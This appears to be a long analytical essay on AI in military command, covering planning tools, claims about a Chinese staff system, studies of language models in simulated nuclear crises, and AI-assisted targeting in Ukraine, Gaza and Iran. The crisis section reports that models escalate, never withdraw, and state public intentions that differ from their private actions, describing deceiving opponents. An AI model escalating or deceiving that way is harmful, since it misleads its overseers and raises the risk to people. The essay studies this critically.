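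In August 2020 DARPA held a tournament of simulated dogfights between programs from eight teams. The winner, which the small company Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their fights. The conditions suited the program. The aircraft had only guns, and the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no sensor does as reliably in real combat. The program also risked only a lost game when it made head-on gun attacks, which American pilots are not allowed to practise because of the danger of collision.

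Three years later the US Air Force flew similar software in a modified F-16 against a piloted one, with safety pilots aboard. Some of this skill carries over to real aircraft because engineers know the physics of flight well enough to simulate it accurately. Nobody has an equally accurate simulator of an enemy general. In the StarCraft game, the enemy units moved to fixed positions at three river crossings and opened fire when anyone came within range. A program that learns to beat that script may learn little about fighting an opponent who withdraws, bluffs or blows up the bridges.

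The best earlier program for the river crossing needed 112,000 simulated battles of training, and Goecks and Waytowich point out that such programs require long training under fixed conditions before use. A staff that moves to a new river can't wait for that training to be repeated. The Chinese researchers Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame* that traditional war-game programs adapt poorly, use simple strategies and cost a lot to build. They propose combining these programs with large language models, which can at least process a description of an unfamiliar situation.

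### Assessing the situation

A language model is trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating this prediction. The first difficulty for a staff officer is that the model contains no information from yesterday's reports. It may also produce a made-up answer, which engineers call hallucination.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides the staff's documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the officer's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to the model to answer from. 謝's *你的專屬 AI 參謀* describes one such system, an "AI staff officer" for war games at a Taiwanese defence institute. 謝 runs an openly available model offline, because using a commercial model means sending the staff's plans over the internet,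 and the model may refuse to discuss military subjects.

Retrieval makes fabricated answers less likely, but the passage most similar to the question isn't always the right one. Monday's report that an enemy battalion is at a bridge may resemble the question more closely than Tuesday's report that the battalion has left.

The Pentagon has introduced such tools widely. *The Machine Staff*, an October 2026 War on the Rocks article arguing for smaller headquarters, describes Agent Network, which the department launched in June. Agent Network continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, but people still select the targets. In August the department added a military version of ChatGPT for planning and logistics documents.

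The public evidence on the PLA concerns what it wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for AI in command, intelligence and targeting, but a request doesn't show that anyone delivered a working system. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prints a sample answer from a Chinese command-and-control model that was asked how many steps lead to a commander's decision. The answer begins with analysing the enemy, judging the situation and drafting a plan. This is textbook knowledge, and reciting it doesn't show that the model can carry out the steps.

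### The digital chief of staff

Identifying what a headquarters doesn't know is harder than summarizing what it knows. Desclaux and Prebot's proposed tool would have found only facts that the commander had listed in advance. But a team from the PLA and China's National University of Defense Technology claims that its system identifies the missing facts itself.

The claim reached the foreign press in April 2026. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) traces it to a paper by lead author Bo Huang in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation*. The Romanian news channel Digi24 calls the system a "digital chief of staff" and reports that it combines language models with live battlefield data and identifies the unknowns on which the mission depends.

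The team tested it in a simulated beach landing against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service. As armoured units moved inland, the system detected enemy movement but no sign of reserves. It treated their absence from the reports as a dangerous gap and recommended sending reconnaissance units to look for an ambush. This ability would be useful if it were reliable, because people often fail to notice that an expected report hasn't come.

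Press accounts disagree about what the headline figure of 43 per cent compares. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the system decided 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders. DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site, reports that it shortened the OODA cycle by 43 per cent. Digi24 reports both that the system decided faster than commanders and that it let the command team act faster than before.

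If the system raced the five experts, the figure measures how much faster a machine is when it replaces them. If the same team worked with and without the system, the figure measures how much the system speeds up their work. A 43 per cent shorter cycle is also a larger gain than 43 per cent faster work. The first cuts a 100-minute cycle to 57 minutes, so the headquarters completes about 75 per cent more cycles in a day, while the second cuts it to about 70 minutes. None of the accounts reports how many of the faster decisions were good.

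The second result, over 90 per cent while the enemy jammed communications, has similar problems. Digi24 and DonanımHaber describe it as the accuracy with which the system recalled vital data, and The Defense Post as accuracy in identifying relevant information. Researchers who test search programs use "recall" in a technical sense, and the paper may too:

recall = relevant items found ÷ all relevant items
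precision = relevant items found ÷ all items flagged

Suppose ten facts are critical and the system flags 69 items, including nine of the ten. Its recall is 90 per cent, but its precision is only 13 per cent, so an officer has to read 60 useless warnings. High recall is therefore of little use to a busy staff unless precision is also acceptable.

Digi24 and DonanımHaber both report that the system has a "cold start" weakness. It has no reference point when a commander is new or has no record of past decisions. It evidently predicts what a commander needs to know partly from his earlier requests and decisions. That could make it a convenient assistant in peacetime, but less so in war, when commanders are killed and replaced. It may also learn an officer's blind spots along with his habits. The researchers trained it for coastal operations and haven't tested it in cities or mountains.

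It is also unclear whether the PLA uses it. CW Pakistan says it is already in service at battalion level, while The Defense Post describes a test. There is reason to be cautious about these press reports, because coverage of the same journal has been disputed before. In January 2024 a newspaper report on another of its papers linked a PLA laboratory to the Chinese company Baidu, whose shares fell 11.5 per cent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the paper showed no such link. It also notes that a research institute of China's state shipbuilding company publishes the journal.

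### From the commander's intent to a plan

The best-documented program for drafting courses of action is COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich built at the US Army Research Laboratory on OpenAI's GPT-4. It relies on a property of language models called in-context learning. A model calculates the probability of each new word from all the words before it:

probability of a text = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

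Whatever stands in the prompt therefore changes the odds of what follows. If the prompt contains a map and some doctrine, a plan that fits them becomes more likely, and nobody has to retrain the model. COA-GPT's prompt contains:

- instructions to act as a commander's assistant and give every friendly unit an order;
- a few sentences of doctrine that name the forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the basic tasks in attack and defence;
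- the commander's objective in plain English, which in the test was to cross the river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize a point on the far side;
- the names and coordinates of the four bridges;
- a list with the number, type and position of every unit on both sides.

In some trials the model also receives a satellite image with the units drawn on it. It returns a name for the plan, a short explanation of why the plan should work, and one order for each unit. The order is either to move to a point and fight whatever the unit meets or to attack a particular enemy unit. Ordinary software translates the orders into game commands and draws them on a map. The officer types his objections, and the model writes a new version. A draft takes seconds, and reaching a plan the officer accepts takes a few minutes. The prompt contains so little doctrine that most of the model's tactical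 knowledge must come from the general text OpenAI trained it on.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the program and simulated each plan ten times. Using only text and no human corrections, COA-GPT scored higher on average than the earlier programs trained by reinforcement learning. After corrections, the best version scored 3.4 per cent lower than a human expert, a good result given that the expert directed his units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start. COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other players did, probably because it couldn't change an order once the fighting had begun.

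The program's task was easier because the prompt gave the position of every enemy unit and the enemy followed the script that the earlier programs had learned to beat. The human corrections also supplied much of the tactical plan. They were the same two instructions in every trial. The second was to send only the scout to one bridge, divide most of the remaining force into two groups and move them towards the enemy's two artillery units.

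In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian army major, grants that tools like COA-GPT could speed up planning and relieve staffs, but the article is subtitled "The Forgotten Lessons on the Nature of War". The scripted enemy illustrates one such lesson, and Goecks and Waytowich themselves want future simulations to include an enemy commander with his own intentions.

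In July 2026, the army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence, its largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin, California. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* reports that leaders can now convey their intent by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but the announcement gives no measured results and still describes the program as experimental.

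Chinese teams have built systems similar to COA-GPT. In *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, Zou, Ding and colleagues present COA-LLM, which uses GPT and DeepSeek models to assign tasks and positions to a simulated swarm. In *Dynamic Task*, Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) use the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for war-game planning, adding a memory and a second stage that revises the plan as the game goes on. These additions address COA-GPT's weakness of giving each unit only one order. Both teams report good results, but in their own simulations.

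### The US Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has compared software with working officers. In 2025 it held three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which companies had about two weeks to write planning tools, which military crews tried out.

| Experiment | Task | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Battle management | Baseline | "Seven-fold" faster, with no more mistakes |
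| DASH-2 | Plans to attack given targets with given aircraft | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3 | Plans that combine air, space, cyber and other forces | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under 1 minute, 97% workable with the best tool |

ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* reports that crews in DASH-1 worked through one scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice. Giving half the crews the tools first would have made the comparison fairer.

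DASH-2 produced the most quoted figure. The rates in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) work out at 1.25 plans a second for the software and one every 5.3 minutes for people, a ratio of about 400. But Major General Robert Claude, who took part in the project, said not all the software's plans were workable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favorable and puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both statements can be true if many of the human plans were also unworkable, as they were in DASH-3.

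A plan with a subtle mistake is useful only after someone has checked it. If an expert needs one minute to check each of the ten plans, the software's plans take about 61 seconds each to produce and check, and its speed advantage falls from 400-fold to about fivefold. According to the official account, two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, an officer would need over 100 hours to read one tool's output, so in practice another program has to choose which plans the officer sees.

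In DASH-3, seven teams of programmers worked with American, Canadian and British operators in Las Vegas in September 2025. The Air Force's own report, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, presents the result as a large gain in both speed and quality. The 97 per cent is more interesting than the gain in speed, because speed matters little if the plans are bad. But it is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent describes typical human performance. Some of that tool's lead will be luck, because it was picked after the event, and the best human crew might also have done much better than 48 per cent. Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores.

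Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, mentioned further reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately given the operators problems outside their training and put them under time pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. All of them had to read about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents beforehand, and people forgot details that the software kept. The 19-minute comparison also leaves out staff work by the company with the best tool, which had standardized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written descriptions into a form its software could use.

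Weather caused trouble again because the simulation couldn't represent it properly, so people announced closed airfields and delays themselves. DASH-3 therefore doesn't show whether the programmers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described in the DASH-2 plans.

If a human crew writes three plans, each with a 48 per cent chance of being workable, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one plan works is 1 − 0.52³, or 86 per cent. Crews compare courses of action to recognize the good plan, and a crew that can do so has a much better than 48 per cent chance of choosing a workable one.

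DASH-3 is good evidence that software can draft usable plans very quickly once someone has prepared the problem for it. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the drafts "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in his team's framework.

The experiments of 2026 were attempts to connect more of these steps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a larger exercise in which crews used several programs together. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that a member of the Space Force led the crew in the latest two-week sprint. The main claim is again that software handles the heavy data processing and people decide faster. Connecting the tools is a harder test than running them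 separately, because one program's mistake becomes the next one's input. If each of 13 steps went right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrected errors between steps, the whole chain would go right only 67 per cent of the time.

A more modest figure comes from Thunderforge, a planning programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, reports that in independent tests planning teams using AI completed their analysis of a mission 36 per cent faster, and that their work was at least as good as that of control groups. The figure also appears in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement by Scale AI, which sells such software. Neither source names the organisation that did the testing. Even so, 36 per cent may be a better guide than 400-fold to the time a headquarters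 would save, because it measures how long a team needs for a whole task, including the reading and discussion that remain after the software has finished.

### Comparing plans and writing orders

Staffs compare courses of action by war-gaming them. One officer plays the enemy and tries to defeat each plan, and the others note where it fails. Software can repeat this more often than people can. Goecks and Waytowich, for example, simulated each of COA-GPT's plans ten times. Specialists have usually needed weeks of coding to set up a simulation, but according to *Media Monitor*, AI agents can do it in hours. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, Losey (2026) reports that a senior US Air Force official said on 30 November 2026 that AI would transform war games in the years to come.

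The simulated enemy is still the weak part. A team under Jia Chenxing, a senior engineer at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University, has tried to supply a better one, or at least a better player. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that the team had built a "virtual commander" for large computer war games that involve every branch of the PLA. It imitates a human commander's experience, way of thinking and personality, including his flaws, and holds supreme command within the games.

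The team keeps the virtual commander inside the laboratory in Shijiazhuang. This agrees with both the Party's insistence on controlling the military and the common Chinese view that people should make the highest decisions. It also makes practical sense, because senior commanders can rarely spare the time for long games, and a stand-in lets their staffs practise without them. It helps that the stand-in has human flaws, because a perfect player would teach officers to fight an opponent they'll never meet. But its realism is limited by its designers' idea of how a general behaves.

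American officers have tried something similar on a smaller scale. In an exercise described in Small Wars Journal (2026), 61 students at the army's staff college played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division for two weeks, while a language model acted as their higher headquarters. Units could train this way without taking up the real headquarters' time. According to the article, the model is a powerful partner "when properly resourced", which meant giving it the same doctrine and operational documents as a human staff. This preparation resembles the way the best DASH-3 company prepared its data.

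If one language model drafts the plan, plays the enemy and judges the result, the comparison loses much of its value. Suppose the drafter and the reviewer each overlook a minefield one time in ten. Both will miss it once in a hundred cases if their mistakes are unrelated, but may miss it once in ten if they rely on the same model and fail for the same reason. Several officers with different training are less likely to all make the same mistake than ten copies of one program.

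Writing the orders seems to be the most mechanical task. A language model can put an approved plan into the required format, and ordinary software can check much of the result. Such checks are worthwhile because formatted orders can contain simple errors. In the sample plan that COA-GPT's prompt gives the model to imitate, the order for an aviation unit carries an infantry unit's identification number. A few lines of conventional code would catch that error, but they would not detect a correctly formatted order that sends a unit to the wrong hill.

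According to McDowell and colleagues, the slow methods of a human staff also help officers understand what the others will do, because the officers repeat an order, discuss it and put it into their own words. They may need this understanding when the radios fail. The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke trained his officers to predict each other's actions without communicating. A staff that saves time by having a program produce the order in eight seconds may lose this understanding. McDowell and colleagues hope that future software will restore it by showing each unit what the others are likely to do, but their examples are fictional accounts of future soldiers.

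A War on the Rocks article argues that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that gathers and formats information, and leave largely intact the part that coordinates the work and is accountable for it. Smaller headquarters would be harder to find and hit, though with fewer people each loss would matter more. The article proposes that the Pentagon test the idea in one headquarters. This would be a better experiment than another speed test, provided that it ran long enough for problems to appear.

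### Language models in simulated crises

The planning experiments test whether a model's plans can work, but not what kind of plans it tends to choose. That tendency matters more as the decisions become more serious, and several researchers have studied it by having language models play governments in a crisis.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed of these studies. Payne, a professor at King's College London, had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources, the fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival.

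On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention in public and chose an action in private, and the two didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the American strategist Herman Kahn. The ladder ran from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear attack. The models received the options only as words, without numbers showing which was more extreme. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and it informed only the side that had the accident.

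No model chose accommodation or withdrawal in any of the games. At most, they reduced the level of violence when under pressure. They showed little sign of the "nuclear taboo", the inhibition that many scholars believe has kept governments from using nuclear weapons since 1945, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. The conflict sped up when each side had reason to believe the other's threats, although deterrence theorists expect this to keep the peace.

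Deadlines changed the results considerably. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one, because it changed from a rather passive player into one willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. An armed force that had tested it only in open-ended scenarios would have badly misjudged it.

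Earlier studies had similar results. Payne summarises a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to small changes in the scenario's description. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

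One good reason not to read these results as forecasts is the small number of games. GPT-5.2's 75 per cent is six wins in eight games, and a fair coin gives six or more heads in eight tosses about one time in seven. The contrast with its four defeats in four open-ended games is less likely to be chance, but it still rests on 12 games.

The game's design also encourages escalation. Every game had a winner, and most ended in a knockout. A player who withdraws from such a game loses, but a real leader who withdraws may save millions of lives and remain in office. The models faced no real consequences. Their training texts include many novels, films and strategy papers in which crises get worse, so they may have written the kind of story the prompt seemed to call for.

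Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show that people would have behaved more cautiously under the same rules. Lamparth and colleagues compared their models with humans, which makes their finding about aggression stronger, but those models are now old. The models' written reasoning also may not explain their moves. Payne regards their remarks about deceiving an opponent as direct observation of strategic thought, but he also asks whether such reasons inform a decision or merely accompany it. He considers these simulations useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

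The objections weigh more against the idea that these games predict what a government with AI advisers would do than against a narrower worry about staff work. A commander who uses a planning program chooses from the options it offers and may not notice that one is missing. If models rarely suggest withdrawal when the prompt describes a contest with a winner, they may also rarely suggest it when a military prompt asks for ways to defeat an enemy. An armed force could test this at little expense by giving a planning program situations in which experienced officers would withdraw or wait, and counting how often it suggests either.

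## 2022 to 2026: sensors, software and weapons joined in war

The planning programs had mostly run in simulations. From 2022, armed forces in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran connected similar software to real sensors and weapons, so that a recommendation could lead to a strike within hours, minutes or, in a few cases, seconds.

### Loops inside loops

The engineering idea behind this is the cyber-physical system. According to a US National Science Foundation definition that Trevino quotes, the parts of such a system work on different scales of space and time. For example, a missile's computer adjusts the fins many times a second, while the headquarters that launched it may take an hour to choose the next target. The fin-control loop runs inside the targeting loop. People can take part in choosing targets, but they can only set up the fin control beforehand.

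Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory applied the idea to a whole battlefield. *War of 2050* (Kott, Alberts and Wang, 2015) describes a workshop where over 30 technologists, officers and futurists imagined a future war. They expected sensors, drones and munitions to fill the battlefield and organise themselves, while programs filtered information and assigned tasks to the sensors. People would still control anything that used force, but only because the workshop assumed that the combatants would obey a ban on autonomous offensive weapons. The participants also expected that connecting so many machines would give an enemy many ways to attack them, through hacking, false signals and electronic warfare.

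In *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, Kott and Alberts (2017) compared what people and machines would each do well in command. They thought machines would be better at collecting data and adjusting a plan quickly, but worse at negotiating, winning trust and spotting a clever deception. They also expected machines to notice conflicting data, though a machine can do this only if it receives both reports.

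In 2004 the control engineer Fei-Yue Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences proposed "parallel systems", in which a computer model of a factory, city or army runs beside the real one. Engineers build the model of an army from data about the real army and experiment on it, for example by sending a simulated brigade down each of three roads a thousand times. The real brigade then takes the most promising road. Its reports are used to correct the model, which produces new forecasts for correcting the plan. Wang later argued that such models must include people as well as machines, and called the result a cyber-physical-social system.

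A simple rule shows how reports can correct the model:

new estimate = forecast + trust × (report − forecast)

Here "trust" is a number between 0 and 1. If the model predicts that an enemy column is 40 kilometres away, a drone reports 36 and trust is 0.75, the new estimate is 37. If the enemy has faked the drone's signal so that it reads 20, the estimate drops to 25. Setting trust at 0.1 would keep the estimate at 38, but true reports would then barely change it either. No fixed setting solves both problems, so the system needs an independent way to tell good reports from bad ones. A constantly updated map of both sides' forces is half of a parallel army, but the wars since 2022 offer no public example of a complete one.

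### One strike from sensor to sensor

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. Suppose an enemy missile launcher has driven into a shed. A drone films fresh tracks at the door, and a receiver picks up a signal from the kind of radio launcher crews use.

Software first has to decide whether the two reports concern the same object, by comparing their times and places. It can then combine them:

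odds afterwards = odds beforehand × strength of first report × strength of second report

A report's strength is how many times more likely the report is if a launcher is there than if it isn't. If one shed in ten in this area hides a launcher, the odds before any reports are 1 to 9. If the tracks have a strength of 6 and the radio signal has a strength of 5, multiplying the odds by both gives 30 to 9, a probability of 77 per cent. This multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent. If an analyst called the signal a launcher's radio because he had already seen the tracks, the second report adds nothing and the true probability is 40 per cent, but the screen would still show 77 per cent.

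Next, a classifier compares the images with examples it has learned, and a database supplies what earlier analysts recorded about the building. The software then matches the target to a weapon. A radar, a tank and a reinforced bunker each need different munitions, and the aircraft or gun that delivers them must be available and within range. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a description of this step by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. He was describing the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed from Project Maven. Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. The commander selects this combination by clicking on a screen.

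*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that once a person has approved a strike, Maven can send the target and the fire order straight to the artillery's computers. Someone used to retype this information, which was slow and caused mistakes but also meant that one more person looked at the target. After the strike, sensors record the damage and the software uses the reports to draw up a new target list, within minutes, according to Klare.

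The table shows where a person can still intervene. The flight times are for a shell fired from 20 kilometres away, a cruise missile flying 600 kilometres at 880 kilometres an hour, and a drone flying at 30 metres per second.

| Step | What a person can still do | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Send another sensor to look | Hours or days, unless the target is about to leave |
| Fusion and recognition | Open the raw reports and check how old they are | Whatever the commander allows; the software needs seconds |
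| Matching and approval | Change the weapon or reject the target | Usually minutes |
| Flight of a shell | Nothing | About 1 minute |
| Flight of a cruise missile | Redirect it, if it has a working data link | About 40 minutes |
| Last 600 metres of a self-guiding drone | Break off the attack, if the radio link still works | 20 seconds |
| Damage assessment | Discover a mistake and stop similar strikes | Until the next strike |

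Planned air attacks leave much more time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour cycle that dates from the Vietnam War. Commanders spend the first 12 hours on guidance. Staffs then take 24 hours to develop and rank targets. Matching the targets with weapons and aircraft takes 30 hours, some of which overlap with other steps. Writing the orders takes another six hours, and crews receive them about 12 hours before the first flights. One of the two authors saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly frustrated by the delay.

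Much of the delay comes from staffs keeping their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, which soon differ between headquarters. A single shared list would save time and prevent some errors, since a crew using an old version may bomb civilians or its own side. It would also leave less time for anyone to object to a target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the main obstacle is getting the data out of individual units, which would be harder than writing the software.

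In the best-known measure of Maven's effect, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. This compares a demonstration of a new system with an actual invasion, so the ratio may not hold in a large war.

### Ukraine: shared maps and drones that finish the attack

Ukraine has used battle-management software since the Russian invasion of February 2022. Its Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites and public internet sources on one map, which units access through the cloud. In October 2026, Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu of China's National Defence University surveyed this and other foreign systems in PLA Daily. They repeated a report that ten Ukrainian drone operators using Delta defeated two NATO battalions in a 2025 exercise called Hedgehog. The result suggests that NATO units were badly prepared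 for drones, but it doesn't show how much of the victory was due to the software and how much to three years' experience of war.

They also describe GIS Arta as a program that generates several counterattack plans and finds gaps in a deployment. Western press reports in 2022 described it more modestly, as a program that matches a reported target to a suitable gun nearby, much as a taxi app matches a passenger to a car. Marichka, a newer Ukrainian program, compares the two sides' forces, estimates losses and draws several courses of action on a map. The commander still chooses the target, the time and the forces. All three programs make recommendations, while people make the decisions and fire the weapons.

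Automation has gone further in small attack drones, some of which can steer themselves into a target once a pilot has selected it. The pilot usually steers by watching video from the drone's camera, but jammers and the curve of the ground often cut the radio link as the drone descends. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. A program on the drone then stores the vehicle's appearance, searches each new frame for the most similar patch and steers towards it.

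Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think-tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs an average of about 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and the true gain must depend on the jamming and the target. It is plausible that the guidance raised the hit rate, though, because the software takes over at the point where many attacks used to fail.

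Li and Ji claim that Russia has gone further. They say its Geran-2 and Lancet drones search for targets, choose them and attack by themselves after an operator sets an area and some restrictions. But Li and Ji don't identify any strike in which this happened, and the ordinary Geran-2 flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

They also credit AI with coordinating over a hundred drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. But President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had used 117 drones, each with its own operator. Ukraine's security service added that AI helped to guide drones that lost their signal. By these accounts, operators mostly flew the drones by remote control over a very long distance.

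### Gaza: recommending buildings and people

Israel's military had automated part of its search for targets before the war in Gaza began in October 2023. A system called the Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for attack. Another, Lavender, rates individuals by how closely their communications, contacts and movements resemble those of known militants. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the military until January 2023, said that the military had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day.

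In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. By their account, an early check had found that the system was right in about 90 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. According to the report, the rules routinely let officers accept 5 to 20 civilian deaths for one suspected militant, and many of the strikes hit family homes.

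The military rejected this description. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It also said that analysts examine each target independently and that officers assess the expected civilian harm of every strike. It denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Both sides agree that software made recommendations and people approved the attacks, but they disagree about what approval involved. An analyst who examines the intelligence himself uses Lavender as a search tool. If he checks only whether the name is a man's, the software has in practice selected the target, even though a pilot or another soldier still releases the weapon.

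More accurate software wouldn't settle every objection. In October 2023 Israel used a program that analysed telephone calls to help locate the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari. The strikes killed him and more than 125 civilians. The identification was correct, and the civilians died because people decided to bomb him where he was.

### Iran: 13,000 targets in 38 days

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion said many specialists were seeing for the first time how the US military uses AI in war. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare cites a White House count of over 13,000 targets struck after 38 days, including more than 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air-defence targets. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) gives a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after the third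 week.

Maven brought together radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications, and helped to rank targets and choose weapons. Its developers had added Claude, Anthropic's language model, in late 2024. Accounts differ on what Claude did in the war. Klare writes that the combined system could generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. A ranked list of such points is close to a target list, so both accounts may describe the same function. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic from its work because the company refused to take part in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

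Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, insisted that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that other commanders distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. By the official account, software recommended, people selected and approved, and the missiles guided themselves to the coordinates they received. Li and Ji add that an American system called AMORPHOUS directed mixed groups of drones that scouted, jammed and attacked, but they don't explain who chose the drones' targets.

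A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Officers could spend longer than that on each because many of them worked at once:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours each works × 60 ÷ targets

The United States hasn't published the number of reviewers. If 20 reviewers had each worked 12 hours a day, they would have had about 14 minutes per target on the first day and 42 on an average day. If three of them had to examine every target, each would have had about five minutes per target on the first day. Some of the checking must have happened before the war, since planners already had many of the sites on file.

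The software also had a defensive use that has attracted less criticism. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the US Air Force's special operations command, said that warnings of Iranian threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now took two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. At 800 kilometres an hour, an aircraft flies over 260 kilometres in 20 minutes but less than one kilometre in three seconds. The software extends what a pilot knows and leaves him to decide how to avoid the threat, and a false warning would usually only lead him to take a detour.

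Israel also used AI in Iran. Li and Ji repeat reports that it had broken into Iran's traffic cameras years earlier and used AI to learn certain officials' movements from the video. As in Biari's case, the AI analyzed intelligence for a later human decision.

### What Chinese unmanned forces have shown

China hasn't fought a war with such systems, so the public evidence consists of exercises and demonstrations. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones as a swarm. In 2018 the company Yunzhou Tech sailed 56 unmanned boats in formation near the Wanshan islands. These developers' demonstrations showed that many machines can keep their positions without colliding. In May 2024, during the Golden Dragon exercise with Cambodia, the PLA showed a rifle-carrying four-legged robot that a soldier operated by remote control.

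These events tested movement and control more than judgement. An observer can't tell from a formation of boats whether the boats could distinguish a warship from a fishing vessel, or what they would do if an enemy jammed their links. The PLA may have tested both in secret, but its public demonstrations fall well short of what Ukrainian drones have to do, which is find a moving vehicle while soldiers on the ground try to stop them.

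### Jamming, decoys and bad records

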